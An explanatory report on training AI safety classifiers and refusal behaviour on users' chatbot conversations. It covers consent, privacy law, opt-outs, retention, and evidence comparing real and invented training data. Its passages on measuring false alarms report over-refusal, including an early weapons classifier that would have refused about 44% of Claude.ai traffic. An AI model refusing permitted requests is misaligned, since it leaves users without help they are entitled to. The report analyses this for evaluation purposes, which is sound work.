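# Using chatbot conversations to train safety systems: consent, privacy and law

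## What a conversation log is and how it reaches a safety system

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, together with details such as the time and the account. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep these logs and train new models on some of them. Some of this training is for safety. Developers use logs of confessions, personal crises and attempted misuse to build systems that recognise such conversations and to teach the chatbot how to answer them. Users wrote their messages for another purpose, often believing that nobody would read them, so this use raises questions of consent, privacy and law.

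Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, 2025). Only some let users opt out, and some kept the logs indefinitely.

### What the log holds

Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects users' prompts and uploads, including files, images, audio and video. It also collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with the internet address, device, general location and time of each request. The record also includes ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has opted out.

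A provider's records can also include notes that the system writes about the user, which can contain claims the user never typed. ChatGPT can save details from one chat for use in later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a separate kind of note, the "safety summary", in which a model briefly records earlier signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, in case they matter in a later chat. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and does not say there whether it trains on them. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so some presumably contain mistakes.

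Nearly all of this is personal data, which in European law means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and is legally responsible for that use. For a consumer chatbot, the provider is the controller. Where a business buys access to Claude, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* treats the business as the controller and Anthropic as a processor, which handles the data on the business's behalf. European law also bars the use of special category data, which includes data on health, sex life, religion and politics, unless an exception applies.

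### Monitoring, investigating and training

A provider may use the same log in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is to monitor a conversation as it happens. Anthropic runs a small model over active chats on Claude.ai to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a detection brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaches of the chatbot's safety training, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Monitoring sometimes includes human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a process in which a small trained team reviews an automated alert about self-harm before the company notifies the friend or relative whom the user has nominated.

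A provider can also keep conversations to investigate them later. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' storage of prompts and replies for its most capable models, including for many business customers who had previously arranged for no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a few approved reviewers can when an automated system flags it. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, according to a passage quoted by a commenter in a forum thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Read literally, the promise seems to allow training a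 system that detects misuse, since that is a safety purpose.

This report focuses on training. Training on a conversation changes a model, which the provider then applies to other people's conversations long after the original has ended. Monitoring and storage matter here mainly because they supply the training data. For example, a flag raised to protect a user can also mark the conversation as a useful training example.

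### The two products

Developers make two things from these logs. One is a safety classifier, a model that scores a message or conversation for harmful content. The score determines whether the content is allowed, flagged or blocked. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the labels can be simple. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier built on a public dataset in which people had labelled each request and reply as safe or unsafe, and each reply as complying or refusing. The developers used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to label the unsafe examples in more detail, covering fourteen kinds of harm and eleven tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards.

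In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, developers never give the classifier the written policy behind the labels. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a written policy directly, without retraining, but the company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. Developers will probably keep wanting labelled conversations for some time, though they don't have to take them from users. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) lists manual collection and machine-generated examples alongside real interactions,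 and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports a mixture of human labelling, existing public datasets and synthetic data.

The other product is a chatbot that has learned, through refusal training, which requests to decline and how, without declining harmless ones. Each training example pairs a request with the reply the developers would prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produces these pairs. Developers give a reasoning model the request together with the written policy and record its answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. Developers then train the chatbot on the original request and the remaining answer, without the policy.

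In a later stage the chatbot generates replies of its own and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here h stands for helpfulness and s for safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. If a curt refusal scores s = 1 and h = 0.2, while a refusal that gives reasons and directs the user to real help scores s = 1 and h = 0.7, training favours the fuller reply. OpenAI adopted this method with GPT-5, replacing an older one that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright.

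The user contributes only the request and the conversation before it to such a pair. The preferred reply comes from a model or an expert. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health. Developers also use logs for testing. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT traffic. This is different from training on the prompts, though a user might not care much about the difference.

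Safety training needs unusual conversations, whereas a developer who wants a chatbot to write better code can use ordinary sessions, which are largely interchangeable between users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so ten thousand messages picked at random would yield about five. A developer who wants real examples has to search for them, and will end up with the conversations that their writers would least like a stranger to read. Capability training gives users better answers, whereas a safety classifier gives the provider a score that it may use to block a message or close an account.

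Someone could reasonably allow a conversation to be used for safety training but not for capability training. A person who talked to a chatbot on a bad night might be glad for the conversation to help it recognise when someone else is having one, but object to its use in improving a commercial product. Another person might feel the reverse. OpenAI asks for a single permission that covers both uses. Anthropic separates them, but in a way that widens the safety use. Its terms include a safety exception, a clause that allows it to train models for its Safeguards team on a flagged conversation, meaning one that an automated system has marked as a possible breach of the rules, whether or not the user agreed to training.

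### One conversation from screen to safety system

Nora, an invented user, writes to a chatbot from an ordinary consumer account. She says she has begun to hurt herself again, and that it started when her brother Daniel Marsh, who is in treatment for alcoholism, moved back into their mother's house on Orchard Lane. The log now holds special category data about two people, one of whom, Daniel, has never dealt with the provider.

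The provider stores the message with the time and Nora's account details. Nora can read it in her chat history, and in some circumstances other people can read it too. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers open users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Nora may not have known any of this when she began to type, and it is debatable whether not opting out amounts to agreement.

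A classifier scores the message almost at once, before any person has read it. Because such conversations are so rare, a classifier sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag harmless ones. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones. Nora sees a banner with a helpline number, but she cannot see whether the same flag has made her conversation available for training despite an opt-out. Anthropic's exception covers conversations flagged "for safety review", and its public explanations do not make clear whether that includes the flag behind a crisis banner.

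If the provider selects the conversation for training, software separates it from the account and masks details that point to a person. OpenAI (2025) describes both steps. Its masking tool is a small model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI has also released for others to use. In the model card's example, the tool replaces a man's name, street address and telephone number with the placeholders private_person, private_address and private_phone. Nora's message would then say that her brother, private_person, has moved back to a house on private_address. The self-harm and the alcoholism would remain in the text, and a neighbour might still recognise the family.

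This is de-identification, which means removing or masking details that point to a person, without a guarantee that nobody can identify them. Anonymous data must meet a stricter test: nobody can any longer identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. OpenAI calls Privacy Filter "not an anonymization tool", in a statement reproduced by uptospeed (2026). European data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so if Nora's masked message counts as anonymous, she loses her data protection rights over it.

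An annotator, a person paid to read conversations and label or rate them, may see the text next. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but it acknowledged to Cox's publication that sensitive details can still get through. These contractors work on the general quality of replies, such as making them less flattering. Labelling conversations for a classifier is a somewhat different job, but it exposes the user in much the same way.

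For Nora's message, the annotator might record that self-harm is present, that immediate danger is unclear and that the chatbot's reply was adequate, but a colleague might disagree. When clinicians judged replies of this kind for OpenAI, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Annotators may also read many such messages in a day, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* lists their welfare among the things that make safety data hard to gather.

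Nobody needs to read the message during training. Developers either add the masked message and its label to the classifier's examples, or pair the message with a better reply than the one Nora received and use both in refusal training. Training then adjusts the model's parameters based on these examples. From this stage on, the concern is how much of Nora's text the model retains and whether anyone could extract it.

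Once the provider deploys the model, it runs on other users' conversations. Those users don't see Nora's message unless a chatbot trained on it repeats part of it. Some may get help sooner because of her message, while others may be blocked because their harmless messages resemble hers. Neither group had any say in how the annotator interpreted what she wrote.

Some months later Nora deletes the chat. It disappears from her history first, and the provider deletes it from its main systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI can keep a copy that it has already de-identified and separated from her account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows up to five years for de-identified training data and up to two for flagged conversations. Deleting a chat does not change models that have already trained on it. Nora could ask the provider to find and erase whatever is left, but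 the masking that protected her may also have removed the only way to find it.

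## What real conversations add to safety training

If invented conversations trained safety systems as well as real ones, providers would have little excuse for using a message like Nora's without her clear agreement. The legal case under European law also depends on whether using personal data is necessary. Whether real conversations are needed depends on the task, which may be training a classifier or a chatbot, measuring how often a chatbot wrongly refuses people, or discovering harms that nobody has listed yet.

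### Searching for rare conversations

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so the innocent share of everything it flags is

999 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.92

About 92% of the flagged conversations are harmless, even though the classifier labels 99% of harmless conversations correctly. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about 100 harmless conversations flagged alongside the 90 harmful ones.

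For a developer looking for training examples, reading flagged conversations is still far better than reading at random, because roughly one in twelve is harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all conversations. The drawback for users is that whoever labels the flagged conversations also reads 999 that broke no rule. If a safety exception covers every flagged conversation, the people who wrote those 999 lose any opt-out they had chosen. The flagged conversations also don't include the ten harmful ones that the classifier missed, so training on flagged conversations alone does little to correct its misses.

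Developers can search more cleverly with active learning, which means choosing for labelling the examples most likely to teach the classifier something. A detailed early account came from OpenAI, before the release of ChatGPT. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. They took a large random batch of traffic, masked personal details and had their current classifier score every item. They then picked items for labelling in three ways:

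- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic;
- from those with high scores, which were probably harmful;
- from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To compare active learning with random sampling, the researchers ran three rounds of training with each method, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and they labelled about 2,000 of these and added them to the training data. Self-harm made up 0.09% of the randomly picked samples and 1.85% of those picked by active learning, or about 2 examples in a batch of 2,000 compared with 37. The share of hateful content involving threats was 22 times higher with active learning. Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category.

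These large gains explain why a provider would want to use its own traffic. But active learning still required people to read harmless users' conversations, since about 60% of the samples it selected turned out to be safe.

### Classifiers trained on other text

Developers could avoid private logs by training on public text. Researchers had been labelling abusive social media posts for years before chatbots became popular. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers trained on such material worked on real chats. They collected 10,166 user messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. An automated tool set aside messages that were very probably harmless, and four of the researchers labelled the rest. About 7% of the messages were toxic.

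The team then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on half of ToxicChat. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of toxic messages caught) and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. A model trained on six older datasets together scored 42.7 and caught 37% of the toxic messages. A model trained on the other half of ToxicChat, about 5,000 messages, scored 72.1 and caught 69%. Among ready-made tools, OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught 12% and Perspective, a widely used comment filter, caught 3%.

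Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how people write to chatbots. People state their views on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly. This explanation is plausible, since the best of the older datasets was built from abusive exchanges with earlier conversational systems. But part of the gap may come from the labels. The same four people labelled both halves of ToxicChat, so a model trained on one half had also learned what those four people counted as toxic.

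Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection, *WildChat*, by offering the public free use of OpenAI's models. They gathered more than a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and ran two existing classifiers over the users' messages. One flagged 8.1% as toxic and the other 6.1%, but they agreed on only 3.7%. When the team checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. Each classifier therefore missed much of what the other caught, and a developer relying on either one would have underestimated how many messages were toxic.

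WildChat's contributors agreed to this use twice. They first saw a screen explaining that the service might collect their messages, the replies and technical details, use them for research and product development, and publish or share them. They then had to confirm in a pop-up that they accepted publication. Anyone who declined could not use the service, so people were in effect trading their data for access, but the request was clear and they had to actively agree. Vicuna's users got only a notice on the demo page, which reserved the right to distribute their dialogues.

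People who accept such terms aren't typical users. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and users shared the link on Reddit. The team suspected that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged as toxic, 89% were sexual and 0.05% involved self-harm. Someone in Nora's position is unlikely to click through a form about publication before starting a chat. Consent on these terms therefore produces many examples of some harms and very few of others.

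*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations, reports huge spikes in daily traffic and discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that wasn't really conversation. Researchers have also found personal details in WildChat that its masking missed.

### Training on invented examples

Anthropic has trained some of its most important classifiers without using users' conversations as examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and restricted content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that had not learned to refuse then wrote requests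 covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team translated and paraphrased this material to add variety. They also needed a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which they bought from contractors rather than taking it from production traffic.

With classifiers trained for chemical weapons, the guarded chatbot refused more than 95% of attempts to get prohibited information in a test set kept out of training. The same chatbot with only its ordinary safety training refused 14%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a newer system on the same kind of invented data. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. The researchers still list data "more representative of production traffic" among the things that might improve classifiers, which suggests that they see realistic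 data as a likely improvement rather than a requirement.

This approach suits weapons because specialists can write down in advance what a chatbot must not explain. Few real users ask for it, so logs would contain little to learn from. The ways a distressed person might hint at suicide are harder to list.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an attempt at broader coverage, with a constitution of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier couldn't just react to alarming words. They also noted that invented prompts tend to be too clean and too similar, so a classifier that looks accurate on them can do worse on real users' messages. To address this, they generated prompts in the style of real collections of text. The method therefore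 still relies on real writing, though it imitates how many people write and doesn't need any one person's story.

The same approach can work for refusal training. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built a dataset called RefuseWeb without any contributions from chatbot users. They took web pages that their scoring models had rated as seriously harmful and used a language model to turn each page into a dialogue. In each dialogue, a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative.

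Researchers trained a small model on various mixtures of data, then trained it further on mathematics problems because such training tends to weaken safe behaviour. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. With raw web text, the model complied 38.8% of the time. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages, with explanations of the dangers, lowered this to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why certain behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Training only on the safest web text raised compliance to 43.8%. The model therefore needed some exposure to harmful material, but public web pages could supply it.

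### Real and invented examples compared

None of these projects trained an otherwise identical system on users' logs, so their results don't show how much better it would have been. Markov and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 2022. They trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 invented ones, and then 60,000 labelled samples from production traffic. They tested each version on other production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

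| Kind of content | Public text | With invented examples added | With production samples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The classifier was close to useless at detecting self-harm until it was trained on production samples. This is the best evidence for training on logs, but it has weaknesses. The production samples were added to the rest of the training data, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The invented examples came from hand-written templates and a GPT-3-generation model, and were partly meant to stop the classifier from treating mentions of particular ethnic groups as hateful. Current models would write far more convincing messages about self-harm.

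In the same experiments, the team gave the classifier another 100,000 production samples that nobody had labelled, to push it towards features that public and production text share. With public text as the only labelled data, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. This matters for privacy because a provider can get some of the benefit of real logs without having people read and label them, though it still has to use the logs.

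Recent comparisons are more favourable to invented data, but they test different things. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) covers text classification in many languages. With up to about 100 training examples, invented and human-labelled text gave similar results. Beyond that, human-labelled text kept improving the classifier, while the benefit of invented text levelled off. If safety classifiers behave the same way, invented examples would be useful early in training, but human-labelled text would be better for further improvement.

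In *Backprompting* (2025), Cheng, Gentile and colleagues at IBM found no such penalty when they built a detector for health advice in chatbots' replies. Their method takes a passage written by a person, has a model invent a question that the passage would answer, and then has the model answer that question. The result reads like chatbot output. A detector trained only on invented text was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for one trained on existing human-written datasets, a gap too small to mean much. Ordering the training so that a mixture of real and invented examples came first raised accuracy to 85.3%. But "real" in this study means published datasets. The team had no production logs to compare with, and complained that only a few corporations have them.

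The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a gap in model-written training data that better writing alone won't close. Models can produce labels that train classifiers as well as human labels do, but someone still has to supply the text. When models write the abusive text too, their safety training makes them less likely to produce certain kinds of harm, so the data may have the fewest examples where a classifier most needs them. Anthropic avoided this problem by using a model without that training.

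Real conversations can also introduce errors into training. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. They extracted about 186,000 judgments by treating each user's next message as a judgment of the previous reply. But users often complained when the chatbot had been right to refuse. A reward model trained with those complaints included scored the correct refusal higher in only 28.5% of test cases. Correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, raised this to 90.4%, but accuracy on harmless requests, where a helpful answer should score higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

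A log records what a user wanted, but for refusal training the developer must decide separately whether the chatbot should have provided it. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of real data, reward models did better when the conversations came from ten times as many users. The variety of users seems to help, and a single model writing all the examples might not reproduce it. This gives providers a reason to collect a small amount of data from every user.

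### Measuring false alarms

Real traffic is much harder to replace when a provider wants to measure how often its system wrongly refuses people. The first, deliberately strict version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then added many more harmless categories to the constitution and reset the thresholds using WildChat and a public set of borderline prompts. They tested the new version, for chemical weapons, on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying Claude.ai users, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic acknowledges that the earlier system frustrated users and made Claude refuse more harmless questions.

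Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long trial of the newer system from 1 December 2025. The classifiers scored production traffic in the background, without blocking anything, and would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 50 in every 100,000. Some of these may have been genuine attempts at misuse, so the figure is an upper limit on wrongful refusals. A provider can obtain such a limit by counting flags, without reading the conversations or training on them. But someone would have to read the flagged requests to find out how many were innocent.

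Volunteered conversations, such as those in WildChat, can partly substitute for production traffic when a provider sets a refusal threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The WildChat rate was too high in both cases, and more than double the production rate in one, but it was the right order of magnitude. That is probably accurate enough for choosing a threshold, though a provider would want to check it on its own traffic before launch.

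Benchmarks are a weaker guide. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of the harmless prompts in seven public test sets. At that rate it would flag about 4,300 harmless conversations in the example of 100,000, while catching roughly 90 harmful ones. The true rate on everyday traffic is probably far lower, because test sets contain many borderline prompts, but nobody can calculate it from the benchmark score. Maini and colleagues tested wrongful refusals on just 300 harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. They found no increase, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest one.

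Testing only on invented data is riskier still. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes image classifiers that researchers deliberately trained to be right on synthetic pictures and wrong on real ones. Anyone choosing between models using only synthetic pictures would have missed the fault. The researchers add that normal training would almost never produce such classifiers, but the possibility is a reason to check models against real data. Yuan and colleagues did this for text by testing on real ChatGPT prompts.

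### Finding new kinds of harm

Invented examples are unlikely to include a harm that their writers didn't think of. In an early round of labelling, the ToxicChat team noticed messages that looked harmless but aimed to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. Their original labels didn't cover these messages, so they added one that did. The classifier trained on the six older datasets caught only 5% of them. Active learning might have missed them too, because it relies on the scores of a classifier that may be confidently wrong. This is a good reason to keep some random sampling, as OpenAI did in 2022.

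Finding new kinds of harm requires someone to read real conversations, including ones that no system has flagged. It may not take very many, and ToxicChat relied on messages from a public demo. Developers also don't have to train on the conversations themselves. Once they understand a new kind of harm, they can add it to the constitution and generate examples.

The case for putting users' messages into the training data is weaker, and it varies with the harm. Anthropic considers weapons classifiers trained on invented examples good enough to deploy. For self-harm, OpenAI's results from 2022 suggest that real messages made an enormous difference, but none of the newer comparisons repeats that test with examples generated by a current model. The result might well be different, particularly if clinicians helped write the examples. Until someone runs that test, a provider that trains on Nora's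 message can reasonably say that the message might help, but not that it is necessary.

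## What providers' terms allow and what users can refuse

Whether a provider may train on Nora's message depends first on its terms. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still trained on consumer chats by default, as King and her colleagues at Stanford had found the year before. Both let users turn this off, but the setting doesn't cover everything, and the companies' terms for flagged conversations differ.

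### Consumer terms in late 2026

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for personal accounts. Anthropic's terms come from its help pages and the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, reproduces that policy beside the previous version. OpenAI's terms come from its help pages and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
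|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Earlier chats after an opt-out | Not used in future training | Not stated; the promise covers new chats |
| Flagged chats after an opt-out | Still used, for safety purposes | No exception stated; nothing specific on safety classifiers |
| Rated chats after an opt-out | Whole conversation may be used | Whole conversation may be used |
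| Temporary chats | Not used to improve Claude; the training page doesn't say whether the safety exception applies | Not used to improve models; may be kept for 30 days for safety |
| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Text linked to breaches of the rules | Up to 2 years if flagged | Kept longer if content or an account is banned; no fixed limit |
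| Human reading | The training and retention pages don't list who may read consumer chats | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement |
| Business customers | Separate agreements apply | No training by default; the organisation can opt in |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's opt-outs treat old conversations differently. Once a user turns training off, Anthropic promises not to use earlier or later chats in future training, though it won't remove earlier ones from finished models or from training already under way. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, so someone who opts out after confiding in ChatGPT for a year has no clear assurance about that year's chats. Deleting them would help, unless OpenAI has already de-identified them and separated them from the account.

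Users may also need to change more than one setting. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on the full environment in which it works, and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change that control. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may decide whether OpenAI can train on the teenager's conversations.

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, rating a reply overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation, so a user can't rate one reply and withhold the rest. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates rated conversations from the user's email address or other ID before using them, and doesn't combine them with the user's other chats. It also leaves out files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

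Users who plan ahead can refuse more firmly by using temporary chats. Anthropic calls these incognito chats and doesn't use them to improve Claude, even if the user has training switched on. If a user saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, the account's usual training setting then applies to it, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. But people don't always know in advance that a conversation will become sensitive. Nora, for example, might have begun by asking how to sleep better.

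A work account usually gives conversations more protection from training, but it can expose them to an employer. According to OpenAI, administrators of business accounts may be able to read their members' content. Under Anthropic's July policy, a personal account opened with a work email address may be linked to the employer's account. An employee in Nora's position might reasonably prefer a personal account with training turned off, since she could suffer more immediate harm if a manager read her message than if it were used for training.

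These terms change often. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. ConductAtlas recorded changes to OpenAI's US policy in May, June and September 2026, several of them about advertising, and its machine-written summary of the September version still includes the training opt-out. The main finding of the Stanford comparison therefore still holds for both companies. The comparison's finding that some developers keep logs indefinitely also still holds, at least for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* confirms that saved chats, including archived ones, stay until the user deletes them or a workspace rule removes them.

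### Anthropic's safety exception

Anthropic had an exception for flagged conversations before it began training on ordinary ones by default. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company did not train on users' conversations unless its systems had flagged them for review or the user had reported them or explicitly opted in. Its *Model Training Notice* listed flagged material as a source of training data, alongside public web pages and datasets from other organisations.

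The earlier policy also said that Anthropic separated flagged text from the user's ID and used it to train safety classifiers and "internal generative models", which are text-writing models that the public presumably never used. Anthropic could reconnect the text to the user if it needed to enforce its rules, so it could still identify users whose conversations were used in this training.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would also train on ordinary consumer chats, with the user's permission. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this partly as a safety measure that would make Anthropic's detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The change covered only new or resumed chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose whether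 to allow training before they could keep using Claude.

Anthropic asked every existing user to decide whether to allow training on their chats, but it set the default to yes. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, Field's report for The Verge, described a large "Accept" button with a smaller training switch below it, already set to "On". Anyone who pressed the button without changing the switch allowed training. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes the change as a move to opt-out, which is a fair description of the design but doesn't settle whether such a click counts as consent.

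Under the policy in force since July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic will use flagged conversations for "model improvement" even after a user opts out. It may do so to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". This exception has the same wording as in the January 2026 version.

The reference to research makes the clause considerably broader. The earlier wording tied training on flagged conversations to detecting rule violations and enforcing the rules. A classifier that recognises requests for weapons fits that purpose easily. Teaching Claude to respond better to someone who is harming herself fits less well, because she hasn't broken a rule for Claude's reply to enforce, but Anthropic could plausibly call it safety research. It could also describe an experiment that deliberately trains a model to behave badly, so that researchers can study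 the result, this way. The clause doesn't define safety research or restrict the training to classifiers.

Anthropic's help pages describe a narrower exception. Anthropic says it "may use or analyze" flagged conversations to improve its detection and enforcement, including training models for its Safeguards team. The page doesn't mention safety research. It also uses "may" where the policy uses "will", although the policy almost certainly doesn't mean that every flagged conversation is used for training. A user who reads only the help page would probably think the exception was limited to catching misuse. Anthropic could fix this by listing the same purposes in both places.

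Neither document defines a flag precisely enough for a user to avoid one. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out*, an analysis of the May 2026 policy, also criticizes it for not defining the criteria for flagging. The exception doesn't require a person to confirm that the flag was right either, so it could cover all 999 harmless conversations flagged in the earlier example.

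ConductAtlas labels the clause unique among the 325 platforms it covered at the time. This suggests that Anthropic is unusually explicit about training on flagged conversations. It is only weak evidence that other companies don't train on them, since they could do so under more general terms.

Anthropic's announcements are less open than its policy about the exception for flagged conversations. In its August 2025 post, the company told users they were "always in control" of the setting and of whether it used their data in this way, without mentioning flagged conversations. In its summary of the July 2026 changes, it also told users they "can control whether your conversations are used" to improve its models. That is accurate for most conversations, but users who rely on these notices won't learn about the exception that matters most for someone like Nora.

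### What OpenAI's terms leave unclear

OpenAI's Europe policy contains no equivalent exception for flagged conversations. OpenAI says it uses the content people share to improve its services if they have training enabled or provide feedback. In an earlier explanation, dated August 2025, OpenAI likewise limited training on feedback to users "whose data control settings allow model improvements". On the most natural reading, a ChatGPT user who opts out and doesn't rate anything also keeps flagged conversations out of training.

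The policy doesn't quite guarantee this, because OpenAI separately reserves the right to use people's content to prevent misuse, which includes monitoring it, whatever their training setting. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and human review among the tools it uses for this. The classifiers and models need training and testing, and the company doesn't explain whether that work counts as preventing misuse or as improving its models, which users can refuse.

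Two other provisions add to the doubt. OpenAI may send selected content to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", and the sentence that allows this doesn't mention the opt-out. The company can also de-identify personal data and use the result to improve its services, and that passage doesn't say that the opt-out applies. These provisions don't show that OpenAI trains classifiers on the conversations of people who have opted out, but the company could remove the uncertainty by promising that the opt-out covers safety classifiers as well as chatbots.

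OpenAI's terms appear to protect users more than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's are clearer about the main case in which a refusal won't work. Someone who objects to any use of a crisis conversation has reason to prefer OpenAI's wording, but should still use a temporary chat.

### How long the records last

Anthropic publishes different retention periods for different parts of the record. Suppose that Nora wrote to Claude on 1 March 2026 and deleted the chat on 1 June. Counting the longer periods from the date of the chat, which is an assumption because Anthropic doesn't say when they begin, the dates would be roughly as follows:

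- If she had opted out and no system had flagged the chat, Anthropic would erase it by 1 July 2026.
- If an automated system had flagged it as a breach of the rules, the text could remain until March 2028 and the classifier's scores until March 2033.
- If she had allowed training, a de-identified copy could remain in the training pipeline until March 2031.
- If she had rated a reply, the data linked to that rating could also remain until March 2031.

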